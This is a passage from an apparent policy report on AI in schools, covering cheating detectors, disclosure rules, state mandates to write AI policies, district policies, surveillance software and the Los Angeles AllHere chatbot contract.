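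Teachers who suspect a student used AI can check the text with an AI detector, software that estimates from patterns in the wording whether a machine wrote it. The evidence on accuracy conflicts. Contractor and Reyes, who used a commercial detector called Pangram, cite Jabarian and Imas (2025), who tested four detectors and found that Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. It did well even on text that students might have put through a "humanizer," a tool that rewrites AI text to escape detection. But *Wording Matters* (Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found detectors inaccurate and biased. Both can be true because products differ and keep changing, so teachers who use the first free detector they find online can't count on Pangram's accuracy.

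Even a good detector can wrongly flag the work of many honest students. Suppose a high school's 1,000 students each hand in 20 essays a year, for a total of 20,000, and the detector catches 90% of AI-written essays but also flags 1% of honest ones.

| | If AI wrote 4,000 essays | If AI wrote 1,000 essays |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 3,600 | 900 |
| Honest essays flagged | 160 | 190 |
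| Share of flags that are wrong | 4% | 17% |

If a ban leads most students to stop using AI, a larger share of the remaining accusations will be false. If nearly everyone obeys, a flag is weak evidence that a particular student used AI.

Detectors also examine only the finished text. In the Middlebury labs, about 70% of the students who could use AI did so, but the share of text that Pangram flagged rose by 22 percentage points. The most common use was asking ChatGPT to explain a concept, which leaves no trace in an essay. A ban on all AI use would prohibit such requests, but no detector could enforce that part of the ban.

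Faculty members whom Mehreen and colleagues interviewed described enforcement in practice. One said their university told staff not to use detectors, so compliance was "just sort of a trust situation." Another relied on personal judgment and gave students the benefit of the doubt. A third admitted that their sense of what AI text looks like might be biased. One confronted students directly, and some confessed, some denied it, and some accepted a failing grade without answering. Another had colleagues who had banned AI completely and spent a great deal of time looking for AI use, meeting students and reporting cases.

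A false accusation can also be hard on a student. Mehreen and colleagues cite research in which students who contested accusations described the stress of gathering old drafts and screen recordings to prove their innocence. A student who writes an essay in one sitting, or by hand before typing it, may have no such evidence.

Altavena (2026) reports in *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* that most states have published guidance on AI, but few of the documents give concrete ways to prevent or detect cheating. New York's education department says AI cheating should carry the same consequences as plagiarism, which range from a meeting with parents to suspension. Some teachers told Gould that this was not clear enough. Samuels promised to work with schools on better "detection mechanisms."

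### AI features inside approved software

In 2023 a district could block ChatGPT by adding one website to a list. Since then, companies have built AI into software that schools had already approved. An address-based web filter can't remove an AI assistant from a reading program hosted on the same site. One district's filter had a similar limitation with Wikipedia, where it could not separate images from text.

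New York is therefore turning off the AI features of about 38 programs, and it will drop any program whose AI features it can't turn off. Klein reports that the change affects Amira Learning, which teaches reading with AI, and products from the publisher HMH. Officials have not published the full list, so most parents and teachers can't tell whether a program they know is on it. Chalkbeat noted that it was also unclear how the city would decide what level of AI was acceptable.

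Samuels acknowledged in an interview that schools may have more AI tools than those 38 programs, because companies add features when they update their products. He said vendors must tell the school system about these changes. If a vendor does not, a teacher may be the first to notice, perhaps when a chatbot appears mid-lesson. Michael Mulgrew, the president of the teachers' union, objected that the policy might leave teachers to police software on their own. Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow the rules. In a second article, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, Klein (2026) described switching off generative AI across a whole district as very difficult and maybe impossible.

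The moratorium in the lower grades is easier to enforce than rules on AI in homework because it mainly governs which software the city gives to children. The city chooses the software and owns the devices, and the children mostly use them with a teacher in the room. If the city missed an update that added AI, some students would be exposed to it until somebody noticed. A high school student writing an essay chooses the tool, the device and the place, and has a reason to hide any use of AI.

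### How the wording of a rule can encourage hiding

Many teachers require students to disclose their AI use rather than banning AI or ignoring it. Mehreen and colleagues collected 694 documents on AI from 101 highly ranked American universities and found nine common rules for students. They then interviewed 20 students and 20 faculty members, who each picked three or four rules to discuss.

| Rule | Universities with the rule (of 101) | What people described in interviews |
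|---|---|---|
| Ask your instructor before using AI | 101 | One student did not ask, for fear of learning that the rules forbade AI while everyone else used it |
| You are accountable for errors or bias in AI content | 98 | Several students said they check what the AI gives them |
| Disclose any AI-generated work | 96 | Students found this the easiest way to acknowledge AI, but some teachers found a one-line statement uninformative |
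| Do not use AI to generate content | 91 | Some students used it anyway when they expected no consequences |
| Passing off AI content as your own is academic dishonesty | 77 | One student said, "I pretend not to use it" |

Mehreen and colleagues conclude that rules framed around misconduct can lead students to hide their AI use, while rules about accountability and disclosure can lead them to take responsibility for it. One student, discussing the dishonesty rule, expected instructors to consider anyone who admitted using AI "lazy" and give them a lower score. Another described an instructor who encouraged AI and asked only for correct citations, which made acknowledging it an ordinary part of the work. One faculty member grades whatever students hand in and holds them responsible for mistakes, whether or not AI made them.

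These interviews can't show how common each reaction is, and they rely on students' own accounts of their behavior. The rules also differ in what they permit as well as in wording. An instructor who says that students are accountable for AI errors implies that they may use AI, so they have much less to hide. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to give similar classes the same permission in different words, then compare what students disclosed with what they did.

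Other evidence supports part of the conclusion. Mehreen and colleagues cite work by Gonsalves and others in which many students did not make required reports of their AI use because they feared the consequences, found the policy unclear or saw uneven enforcement. In the Middlebury survey, requiring citation cut the share of students likely to use AI by almost 12 percentage points compared with no restriction. Some students may therefore prefer giving up AI to declaring it. Others may not know how to comply, as only 31.4% said they knew how to cite AI properly and 19.0% found the AI rules in their courses unclear.

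Like the bans on citing Wikipedia, disclosure rules can penalize honesty. An instructor can reduce that risk by stating in advance that disclosed use will not lower a grade, and by giving an example of a good disclosure that says what the student asked the AI to do and what they changed afterward. Four of the faculty members pointed out that a one-sentence disclosure can make acceptable and unacceptable uses look alike.

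### Who pays when others ignore the rule

The best argument for AI rules that teachers can't fully enforce is that some students follow them anyway. The survey and the randomized scenarios both suggest they do, and even if students exaggerate, a fraction of the drop they report would be a real change. Contractor and Reyes suggest that a policy can also work by telling students which uses their college considers appropriate. A student who doesn't know whether summarizing a chapter with AI is cheating may welcome an answer. Samuels hopes for a similar effect on parents, who can do more than a school about homework. He said the city's phone ban had started useful conversations about managing students at home.

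Adults can weaken these norms by their own behavior. Some New York students told Gould that staff were using AI for slideshows, quizzes and posters. One returned to school to find a large AI-generated picture of the school's hawk mascot on the wall. The policy allows this, but several students thought staff should give up AI if students had to.

The main objection to bans is that students who obey them may be worse off than those who do not. In the Middlebury experiment, graders rated the essays of students who could use AI 0.34 standard deviations higher without knowing which students those were. That is enough to move an average essay to about the 63rd percentile. If a few students ignore a ban and the teacher grades essays against one another, the rest lose marks for following the rule. Some Middlebury students called bans unfair for this reason. One student interviewed said that students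 would not follow a complete ban because they had seen classmates use AI, get away with it and even earn better grades. If women comply more than men, as the survey answers suggest, bans would put them at a disadvantage more often.

School bans may also affect poorer students more. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that middle- and upper-income children would learn to use AI outside school while poor children in New York would not. This argument is weaker if the bans mostly stop children from having a chatbot do their exercises. New York's two 45-minute high school lessons are meant to fill part of the gap, but nobody has yet measured whether they teach students to use AI well.

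Schools can avoid much of the unfairness by grading work that they can supervise. At Utah State, the weekly interview counted for 70% of the grade on each assignment, so students earned little for code they could not explain. Of the students surveyed, 90% said the interviews motivated them to understand their code better, and 65% said the interviews helped them avoid relying on AI too much. But 15-minute interviews with 96 students take 24 hours of staff time a week, which the instructor shared with 11 trained teaching assistants, and the course gave up one of its three weekly classes to make room. A high school teacher with 120 students and no assistants would need 30 hours a week. Having students write graded essays in class takes much less staff time but uses up teaching time.

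## State laws and guidance that ask districts to write AI policies

New York City and Los Angeles restricted AI on their own initiative, but at least eight states now require districts to adopt some kind of AI policy. Six of the eight mandates date from 2026 or had their first deadline that year. Most states also publish guidance on AI. So far, there is evidence on what the policies contain and who has heard of them, but almost none on whether they change what students do.

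### What Ohio's law requires

Ohio has one of the shortest of these laws. Section 3301.24 of the Ohio Revised Code, *Artificial intelligence policy*, which legislators passed as part of the 2025 state budget, has four sentences and two deadlines:

1. By December 31, 2025, the state's Department of Education and Workforce had to write a model policy covering appropriate use of AI by students and staff for educational purposes.
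2. By July 1, 2026, every school district, community school (Ohio's name for a charter school) and STEM school had to adopt a policy on the use of AI. It could adopt the state's model.

Only the model policy has to cover appropriate use. A local policy can contain anything, so a board could probably comply with a single sentence. The section gives districts no money, does not require them to send their policies to the state, and sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

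Axios' *Ohio schools must set AI policies by mid-2026* (2025) reports that the same budget law required districts to ban phones during the instructional day by January 1, 2026. Legislators decided what the phone rule had to do but let each board decide what its AI policy would do. Ohio's AI mandate therefore resembles the weakest state bullying laws, which let districts write almost anything.

Even so, a bare mandate can get a board to act. Christopher Lockhart, the chief information officer of Columbus City Schools, told Tech & Learning that the state had offered good AI resources for years, but nobody had pushed districts to say whether they would use AI. He had also argued in 2025 for flexible guidelines, because AI was changing and becoming part of other technology. A detailed statute could have become outdated before the first boards voted on their policies.

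### What a district gets when it copies the model

The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce encouraged districts to adopt its model or write a customized version. The text, *AI in Education* (2025), takes up about three pages, with blanks for the district's name. Its main rules are:

- Teachers decide how students may use AI on each assignment and explain this in the syllabus or instructions.
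- Students may use AI for help such as brainstorming or feedback, but AI work may not replace their own, and they must cite it.
- Nobody may use a tool that the district has not approved, and no assignment may require a tool that the district can't provide.
- AI tools must comply with privacy law and the district's existing purchasing rules.
- A workgroup that includes teachers, board members, students and outside representatives advises the district and helps keep the policy up to date.

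Some of the sentences are instructions to the district. The section on cheating, for example, ends with the instruction that the district "should specify procedures for investigating and addressing suspected misuse." A board that copies this word for word adopts a policy that calls for a procedure but gives teachers none to follow when an essay looks suspicious.

The model also includes a promise of "AI literacy" for all students, but Government Technology reports that the state has not set learning standards for AI. Chris Woolard, an official at the education department, said he fully expected to revise the model as the technology changed.

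*Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026), by the law firm KJK, lists further gaps in the model policy. KJK sells reviews of AI policies, so it has a reason to find gaps, but most of them are easy to confirm in the policy's text. The model policy does not mention AI detectors, sets no penalties, and addresses special education only by giving special education teachers a place on the workgroup and suggesting that districts review related policies.

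Special education is the most serious of these gaps because a court has already ruled on a case involving AI. In 2025 the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Ohio ruled against a Tennessee district over a student with dyslexia who had graduated with a 3.4 grade point average. He had dictated topics into a computer, used an AI program to write the papers, and corrected them with Grammarly. The court held that this kind of help had hidden his inability to read, and that the district had denied him the education federal law guarantees. AI was only one of several accommodations in the case, but a teacher who follows Ohio's model policy could allow the same arrangement because the policy doesn't distinguish between AI that helps a student learn a skill and AI that replaces the skill.

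### What Ohio districts did

Some districts had AI policies before the law required them. Worthington, near Columbus, had one by July 2025. When the Dayton Daily News reviewed policies in its area before the deadline, it found that eight districts had one and many did not. The Ohio School Boards Association was already selling or supplying ready-made policies to its members, including one on AI, so boards could easily get one.

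Columbus, the state's largest district with about 46,000 students, spent almost a year on its AI policy, which came to a vote on March 31, 2026. The policy leaves student use of AI on assignments to the teacher, according to WOSU's *Columbus City Schools to consider new AI policy giving teachers discretion* (2026). WOSU also describes AI as a tool that supports learning and does not replace student effort. That closely follows a sentence in the state's model policy, so even a large district with a chief information officer seems to have borrowed some wording from the state.

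Cleveland's board voted unanimously for its policy on June 23, eight days before the deadline. Signal Cleveland found that entire sections match the state's language. The district also blocks unapproved AI tools on its wifi.

Signal Cleveland asked three people what they thought of the district's policy. Amara Owens, who was about to start 10th grade, could not tell whether the district meant to bring AI into lessons or only to let teachers use it if they wanted. Chris Serio, a high school English teacher, said the policy did not address his students' difficulty judging media and technology, and suggested that they pass a test before using AI. Victor Lee, who studies AI in schools at Stanford University, praised the state's model for covering privacy and purchasing as well as cheating. He wanted a clearer explanation of what AI literacy means for students and staff, and said teachers would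 need training to teach it.

Haq (September 2026) reported in *How are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement?* that each district was carrying out the requirement in its own way. Ohio does not appear to have published a count of how many districts met the deadline or how many copied the model policy, and the law doesn't require one.

The mandate almost certainly increased adoption, since many Dayton-area districts had no policy and surveys cited by Signal Cleveland suggest that only about a quarter of districts nationally have one. But counting adopters would be of little use in judging the policies' effects, because a board can copy the model policy without deciding how its teachers will handle suspected cheating.

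### Tennessee acted first

Tennessee's law requiring AI policies took effect on March 11, 2024 (Tennessee Department of Education, 2024), more than a year before Ohio's passed. News outlets and lawyers have repeatedly and wrongly called Ohio the first state to require them. Examples include WHIO's *Ohio becomes first state to require AI policies in public schools* (2026) and KJK.

*Tennessee SB 1711 (Use of AI Technology by Students)* (2024), reproduced in the legal database AGORA, requires every district and charter school to adopt a policy on how students, teachers and staff may use AI for instruction and assignments. Schools had to put the policy into practice by the 2024–25 school year. Like Ohio's law, the Tennessee law does not specify whether districts should ban AI, encourage it or do something in between. State Senator Joey Hensley, who sponsored the bill, left that open deliberately,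 according to *These State Lawmakers Want All School Districts to Craft AI Policies* (Klein, 2024).

Tennessee also requires every district to send the state its policy by July 1 each year, along with a description of how it will enforce the policy in the coming school year. The state can therefore tell which districts have a policy and could compare the texts, but it can't tell from these documents whether teachers follow the policy. Similarly, the FCC could not judge a web filter from a district's certification.

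A public university board that failed to adopt a policy had to appear before a legislative committee and explain itself, but the law sets no consequence for school districts that did not adopt one.

Tennessee districts had less than four months between the law's passage and the first report. In mid-June 2024, about two weeks before the report was due, Rutherford County was still working on its policy, Tennessee Firefly (2024) reported. Legislators did not direct the state education department to provide guidance and fund training until 2025, according to Jayashankar, a lawyer who wrote about the two statutes. Ohio handled the timing better, releasing its model policy in early January 2026, according to KJK, nearly six months before the districts' deadline.

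### Mandates in other states

According to Chalkbeat (2026), at least 13 states have passed laws on AI in education, and these most often direct state agencies and districts to write their own guidance. Some don't bind districts, such as the Illinois law, which requires only the state board to publish guidance.

The table covers mandates on districts. It draws on FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026), K-12 Dive, and the Education Commission of the States (2026), which tracks education policy for state officials. Florida's entry comes from WLRN's *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges* (2026). Education Week last updated its running list, *Which States Require Schools to Have AI Policies?* (Bushweller, 2025), in November 2026.

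| State and year | What districts must do | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, 2024 | Adopt a policy and report it every year | Report must include an enforcement plan |
| Arkansas, 2025 | Adopt a policy, as other public bodies must | An employee must make any final decision |
| Ohio, 2025 | Adopt a policy by July 1, 2026 | Districts may copy the state's model |
| Idaho, 2026 | Adopt a policy in line with a state framework | State must recommend a training plan |
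| Maryland, 2026 | Adopt a policy in line with state guidance and name an AI coordinator | Paid training and a rubric for judging AI tools |
| Oklahoma, 2026 | Adopt a policy before the 2027–28 school year | Parents may opt children out of AI tools |
| Virginia, 2026 | Adopt and enforce a policy in line with state guidance | Pilot program to fund and evaluate uses of AI |
| Florida, 2026 (state board rule) | Add AI rules to internet safety policies | Covers charter schools too |

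Florida districts will add their AI rules to the internet safety policy, which most already have because federal law requires one for discounts on internet service. That saves paperwork, but few students are likely to read a new section at the end.

The other 2026 laws require more than Ohio's. In Idaho, Maryland and Virginia, local policies have to match state guidance, so the state can influence what they contain. Maryland also funds what McDonnell and Elmore called capacity building. Its education department will train teachers, who can then train others, and each district will have a designated person responsible for AI. But the department released its guidance shortly before the summer, and districts had to have policies by the fall, according to Maryland Matters' *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies*.

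Most AI policies restrict students, but Oklahoma's law also sets rules for districts and school staff. Districts must tell families every year which AI tools they use and what student data those tools collect. Parents can help enforce the law, because those who opt a child out of a tool will notice if a teacher assigns it anyway. The law also bars schools from relying mainly on AI for grading, discipline and other important decisions.

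Lawmakers in other states proposed stronger ways to make districts comply. A West Virginia bill would have automatically applied the state's model policy to any district that did not adopt an adequate one by July 2027. A South Carolina bill would have let parents sue. Both would have addressed a weakness in Ohio's law, which has no consequence for a board that never votes. FutureEd was following 71 bills in 27 states, and the 11 it listed as enacted by early June 2026 did not include the West Virginia or South Carolina bill.

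### What state guidance covers

Far more states publish guidance on AI than require districts to write a policy. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico for *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, a University of Washington study from November. The 36 documents total 1,539 pages, including 2 from Hawaii and 408 from Illinois.

Two researchers read every document and recorded which topics on a list it addressed. They agreed 86% of the time before discussing their differences, and then used an AI model to look for mistakes. The model flagged 145 of 1,080 entries, and the researchers accepted 60 of its corrections after checking them by hand.

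| Topic or audience | Share of the 36 documents |
|---|---|
| Data privacy | 97% |
| Academic integrity | 97% |
| Bias in AI systems | 97% |
| Training for staff | 92% |
| Preparing students for work | 86% |
| Evaluating vendors | 83% |
| A roadmap or timeline | 56% |
| Deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) | 50% |
| Funding or budgets | 47% |
| Rural or underserved students | 42% |
| Technology staff as an audience | 33% |
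| Students as an audience | 22% |
| AI companion apps | 22% |

These figures show only whether a document mentions a topic and don't measure the quality of its advice. Nearly every document recommends training, but Memon and colleagues found that the documents generally don't explain who should run it, what it should cover or how it would fit into a teacher's schedule. Many also promise "personalized learning" without naming a product that provides it or citing evidence that it works.

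The topics that appear in almost every document tend to be those that existing law already covers. States can cite federal statutes on student privacy, but no comparable body of law exists for AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or partners. Most of the documents that discuss companions or deepfakes date from 2026 or were updated that year. Fewer than half of the documents set a review schedule, although Bushweller notes that a policy approved one year will probably need updating the next.

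Five in six documents tell districts to evaluate vendors, but only one in three is addressed to technology staff, who would probably do the evaluating. That low figure matters most for small districts. In a district without technology staff, a principal or a teacher would have to work from a document written for administrators in general. Some states do give practical help. Montana, Michigan and North Carolina supply scoring sheets for AI products, and Rhode Island advises districts to put a spending limit in their contracts.

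### Where the guidance comes from

Memon and colleagues identified 328 distinct sources in the documents. Apart from government bodies and laws, the most common was TeachAI, a coalition that offers schools a toolkit and sample policy text. It appears in 28 documents (78%). Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science in schools and helped launch TeachAI, appears in 16, as does the education nonprofit Digital Promise. The three organizations wrote the toolkit together.

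Shared wording is better evidence of TeachAI's influence than a citation, because a state may list TeachAI among dozens of links and ignore it. Wyoming's guidance reproduces TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Across all the documents, the researchers found 88 sentences that nearly matched TeachAI's.

States also cite one another, mostly a few that published early, such as Oregon, North Carolina and Washington. In 53 of the 61 citations, a state only points readers to another state's work, and in the other eight it adopts part of that work. Ohio, for instance, built on Washington's scheme for levels of student AI use. The paper discloses that its first author co-wrote Washington's guidance.

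Borrowing text is reasonable when 35 education departments face the same problem with few specialists. But Memon and colleagues point out that technology companies have funded organizations such as Code.org, and they criticize the urgency with which many documents present AI as something schools have to adopt to prepare students for jobs. A district that copies its state's text may be adopting sentences that a national nonprofit wrote without any particular district in mind. Among the 22 documents that credit contributors, 15 name teachers, five name students, and none names a parent.

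The researchers also tested whether a state's circumstances affected what its guidance covered. They found that rural states did not discuss rural students more often and richer states did not say more about training and budgets, although one would expect both if states wrote for their own districts. States that mentioned rural students were, if anything, less rural than the others, but that difference could be due to chance. The one clear exception was that states with higher Native enrollment were more likely to discuss Native students.

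These tests are weaker evidence than they seem. Only three of the 36 documents don't mention training, so comparing school spending between those that do and those that don't could have detected only a very large difference. The budget test was more balanced, with 17 documents that discuss budgets and 19 that don't. The typical state in both groups spent between $17,000 and $18,000 per student. But spending per student measures schools' resources, and the guidance comes from a state office, which may be poorly staffed even in a rich state.

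In *Leading Through Uncertainty*, a September 2026 report, Harrison, Pangelinan and Dusseault concluded that most states had not yet built the strategies, evidence or support that schools would need to use AI widely.

### What district policies say

Jody Britten's *Study: The National AI Policy Landscape in K–12 Education*, published in July 2026 by the education technology site EdSurge, is the best recent count of local policies. Britten sorted the public documents of 122 districts and schools in 38 states into five levels.

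| Approach to AI | Share of 122 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages AI throughout the district | 3.3% | 4 |
| Has a framework with approved uses and training | 27.9% | 34 |
| Lets each teacher decide | 44.3% | 54 |
| Restricts AI tightly | 17.2% | 21 |
| Prohibits AI | 7.4% | 9 |

The most common policy, like Ohio's model, leaves decisions about AI use to the teacher. This makes sense because the right rule differs between a typing class and a poetry class. But a student with six teachers may have six different rules, and teachers who have never used a chatbot have to write their own.

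About a quarter of the sample restricts or bans AI. Britten's article gives the figure as "nearly 30%" in one place and "nearly 25%" in another, but the percentages for the individual levels add up to 24.6%.

Only 19 of the policies (15.6%) mention state guidance, although 63% of the districts and schools were in states that had published some. At least three-quarters of the policies in those states therefore do not mention it. However, a district can use guidance without citing it. Cleveland's policy shares whole sections with the state's model, a connection that a researcher looking only for citations could miss. A policy copied from an association may not mention the state either. In Montana, which has no mandate on the list above, boards in Missoula, Florence and Stevensville were deciding in June 2026 how much "boilerplate" to take from their school boards association, according to GovTech's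 *Montana School Boards Gradually Adopt AI Guidelines* (2026).

About two-thirds of the policies mainly address students, and 22% address both students and staff. Britten argues that this emphasis is wrong because most districts she worked with in the past year had faced greater risks from adults. For example, staff had uploaded copyrighted teaching materials to personal AI accounts or shared special education records without removing students' names. Britten does not count these incidents, and districts that seek advice may have more of them than others.

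Britten runs the AI and Education Studio, which works with districts on AI, and her scale reflects a view of what districts should do. The policies at the top encourage AI, and the article calls them "progressive" and describes prohibition as "a holding pattern." The same numbers could instead mean that most districts are sensibly cautious about a product with uncertain benefits for children.

The sample has larger problems. Britten calls it "structured" but doesn't explain how she chose its members, which include individual schools as well as districts. She used public documents, so districts that had no policy or hadn't put theirs online would be hard to include, and small districts are probably underrepresented as a result. Her state averages may rest on very few policies, since 122 policies across 38 states is about three per state. Britten also says that local policies follow when guidance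 becomes a legal mandate. That is plausible, but the article gives no figures comparing states with and without mandates.

### Who knows the rules

A Center for Democracy and Technology survey found that 85% of teachers used AI in 2024–25 but only about half received any training or information about it from someone at their school, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026).

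A survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, released in May 2026, produced a lower figure. K-12 Dive reports that 82% of teachers had received no formal guidance on how to use AI in their jobs. The two surveys asked different questions. A colleague's advice could count as information but not as formal guidance. The Gallup question was also about teachers' own work, so a teacher whose district had a detailed policy on student cheating could truthfully answer that they had received none.

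By October 2025, 34 states had published guidance on AI, but seven months later fewer than one in five teachers reported receiving any through their school. Few teachers are likely to look up a state document, so most will see its advice only if a principal passes it on.

Memon and colleagues cite a 2026 Common Sense Media survey of 1,017 teenagers from all 50 states, in which 70% used AI tools for schoolwork. The survey found that 35% did not understand their school's rules on AI, so they could break a rule without knowing it, and 73% said their teachers had not had important conversations with them about how AI works and how to use it.

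The 35% could include students whose school had no rule, students whose teachers disagreed, and students who had not paid attention. Each group would need something different. A state mandate could help the first group, but if a board responds by leaving decisions to teachers, the second group may grow.

The survey sampled 1,017 teenagers, about 20 per state on average, which is far too few to tell whether students in Ohio or Tennessee understood their rules better than others did. To test Ohio's mandate with a difference-in-differences design, researchers would need to ask several hundred students there and in neighboring states the same question before and after July 2026. They would still have to find out whether students who understood the rules used AI differently.

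## Who checks the products that schools buy

A written AI policy leaves many important decisions to whoever buys the software and chooses its settings. Ohio's model policy bars any AI tool that the district has not approved, and most state guidance tells districts to evaluate vendors. In most districts, a very small staff therefore has to judge whether a product protects student records, whether it works, and what happens when a child types something alarming into it outside school hours.

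### Technology staff and budgets

CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026) has the most recent national figures, from a survey that 607 district technology leaders answered between January and March 2026. Districts without a technology leader had no one to respond, so the results probably overstate what the smallest districts can do.

| District enrollment | Technology staff, in full-time equivalents | Technology leaders paid under $100,000 |
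|---|---|---|
| Under 1,750 | 78% have one to three | 53% |
| 1,750 to 5,999 | 52% have six or fewer | 18% |
| 6,000 to 24,999 | 39% have 11 to 20 | 4% |
| 25,000 to 149,999 | 64% have 50 or more | 4% |
| 150,000 or more | 60% have 50 or more | 0% |

The bottom row means little because its salary percentages are consistent with only eight respondents. The top row matters most because it covers districts with fewer than 1,000 students, which make up nearly half of all American districts. The most common technology staff is therefore probably one to three people, who also have to keep the network running and repair the laptops.

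Security is the weakest area. In the survey, 65% of leaders said they had too few staff for cybersecurity, compared with 34% for ordinary technical support. The same share had no dedicated security budget, and 52% said their staff lacked the skills. A year earlier, according to THE Journal's *Majority of Districts Lack Dedicated Cybersecurity Funding* (2025), 61% of districts paid for security out of general funds, where it competes with salaries and buses.

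The share of the districts with some kind of AI guidelines rose from 57% in 2025 to 79%. If 65% lack security staff, at least 44% must have guidelines for how teachers and students use AI but not enough people to examine the tools.

Of the districts surveyed, 86% vet free software before schools use it, and 65% send it to the technology staff for review. For purchases, 55% require vendors to supply information about safety and 41% about the evidence behind the product's design, while 31% require no information on any of the survey's five measures of quality. A vendor's own statement is a starting point, but a district with two technicians has little means of testing it. Procedures also work only if people follow them, and one respondent complained that supervisors still bought technology without doing any research.

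CoSN did not break these results down by poverty. Poor students probably have more at stake, whatever their district's staffing, because they are more likely to rely on a school laptop for everything they do online. A student with a second computer at home can keep a diary where the school can't see it.

### Software that watches students

A teacher can satisfy CIPA's monitoring duty by walking around a computer lab, but cannot watch a laptop that a student takes home. In CoSN's survey, 88% of districts now give every high school student a device. Companies such as Gaggle, GoGuardian, Securly and Bark sell software to do this monitoring. In a 2022 report, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey urged the FCC to make clear that CIPA does not require constant surveillance of students.

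The products look for much more than the obscene images that concern CIPA. *Beyond the Classroom*, in the Northwestern Journal of Technology and Intellectual Property, explains that Gaggle connects to a school's Google or Microsoft accounts and scans emails, documents and pictures for signs of self-harm, drugs or violence. UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7* reports that 86% of the companies studied monitor students around the clock and 71% use AI to flag activity, but only 43% have people review the flags. It also reports that 29% produce risk scores for students. The study covered only 14 companies, but they monitor a great many children. The Knight First Amendment Institute, citing the New York Times, reports that nearly half of American students are under such monitoring.

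Schools buy the software largely because they are short of staff. *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024), an essay from the policy institute RAND, describes administrators turning to it because they lacked the money and people to handle a youth suicide crisis. But the software can only flag students, who still need to talk to a counselor, and the district may not have one available. The Future of Privacy Forum (2021), a nonprofit that studies data protection, warned that identifying a student without offering support would at best achieve nothing.

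The software's benefits remain unproven. K-12 Dive reports that RAND's interviews with school staff and health care providers found cases in which the software helped, but the interviews can't show how often this happens. According to the RAND essay, which Time also published, nobody had recorded how many at-risk students the programs missed, or whether the students they flagged received care or had a violent encounter with police. In 2025, a joint investigation by the Associated Press and the Seattle Times found no independent study showing that the software reduced suicides or violence, according to The Independent.

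A district can't tell from its own records whether the software prevents suicides. Roughly 10 in every 100,000 American teenagers of high school age die by suicide each year. At that rate, a district with 2,000 high school students would average one death every five years. A state with 500,000 high school students would average about 50 deaths a year, and that count would typically vary by about seven from chance alone. Even if the software prevented a fifth of those deaths, the effect would be hard to detect in one state in one year. Only a study across many states, over several years, could give a district the evidence it needs before buying.

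Gaggle's monitoring software sent the Lawrence, Kansas, school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, or about four a day. School officials dismissed almost two-thirds of them, including over 200 that came from homework. If each alert took 15 minutes to review, the total would be 300 hours of staff time, around 200 of them spent on alerts that officials dismissed. Students have sued the district over the software. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) also describes students whom police arrested after software misread a joke or a private conversation. A counselor who knows the student might have cleared up some of these cases in a minute, but has no chance to do so if the alert goes straight to the police.

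The software also creates a new store of private information about students. When reporters from the two news organizations asked Vancouver Public Schools in Washington state for records about its monitoring, they inadvertently received access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents with the names still in them. In one, according to Fortune (2025), a gay teenager wrote about homophobic parents. The files had no password, so anyone with the link could read them. A staff member could have found the problem by opening one link without logging in. That test needs no special skill, but a district that trusts its vendor may assume the vendor has already done it.

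### The Los Angeles chatbot

The Los Angeles school district has far more technical staff than most districts, yet one of its AI purchases went badly wrong. According to Seshadri, a reporter for the news site EdSource, the district signed a $6.2 million contract with the startup AllHere on July 1, 2023. AllHere was to build "Ed," a chatbot that could tell families in many languages about a student's grades, tests and attendance.

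AllHere had little experience with AI. Government Technology's *FBI Raids LAUSD Superintendent's Home in AI-Related Probe* reports that the company was best known for automated messages to families, such as when a child missed school. It competed against two other bidders, and district rules called for a panel to score the bids. The district was also to share in the profits if other school systems bought Ed, which gave it a financial reason to want the product to succeed while it was supposed to be judging whether the product worked.

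The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, unveiled Ed in March 2024, but only a small number of schools tried it. By June, AllHere had laid off or furloughed most of its employees, and the district switched the chatbot off. Education Week (2024) reported that experts blamed an inexperienced vendor, a rushed timetable and the lack of a clearly defined problem for the tool to solve.

A former AllHere engineering director, Chris Whiteley, had meanwhile tried to warn officials about student data. Keierleber (2024), in *Whistleblower*, reports three main allegations:

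- Every request to the chatbot included the student's personal information, even when it was irrelevant. In source code that Whiteley shared, a prompt of "Hello" came with grades and progress toward graduation.
- AllHere passed this information to other companies that did not need it.
- Servers outside the United States processed seven of every eight requests.

AllHere had laid Whiteley off that April, so he may have had a grievance, though the code supports part of his account. EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024) reports that the district said it had closely reviewed the platform for privacy. The district also said its contract barred AllHere from storing student data abroad without written consent, which does not fully address the allegation about processing data there.

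AllHere's contract required it to follow the district's security policies, and Tony Aguilar, a district official, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the conduct Whiteley described would have breached the agreement. But someone still had to check what the software was sending. Whiteley said he had written to the district, its inspector general and state education officials, and that none of them answered. The state education department told Keierleber that it did not directly oversee AI programs in schools and had no authority to decide which ones a district could use.

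In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors. The table lists the allegations from its announcement, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*.

| Subject | What she allegedly told investors in 2021 | What prosecutors say was true |
|---|---|---|
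| Revenue in 2020 | About $3.7 million | About $11,000 |
| Cash on hand | About $2.5 million | About $494,000 |
| Customers | New York City and Atlanta schools, among others | No contract with either |

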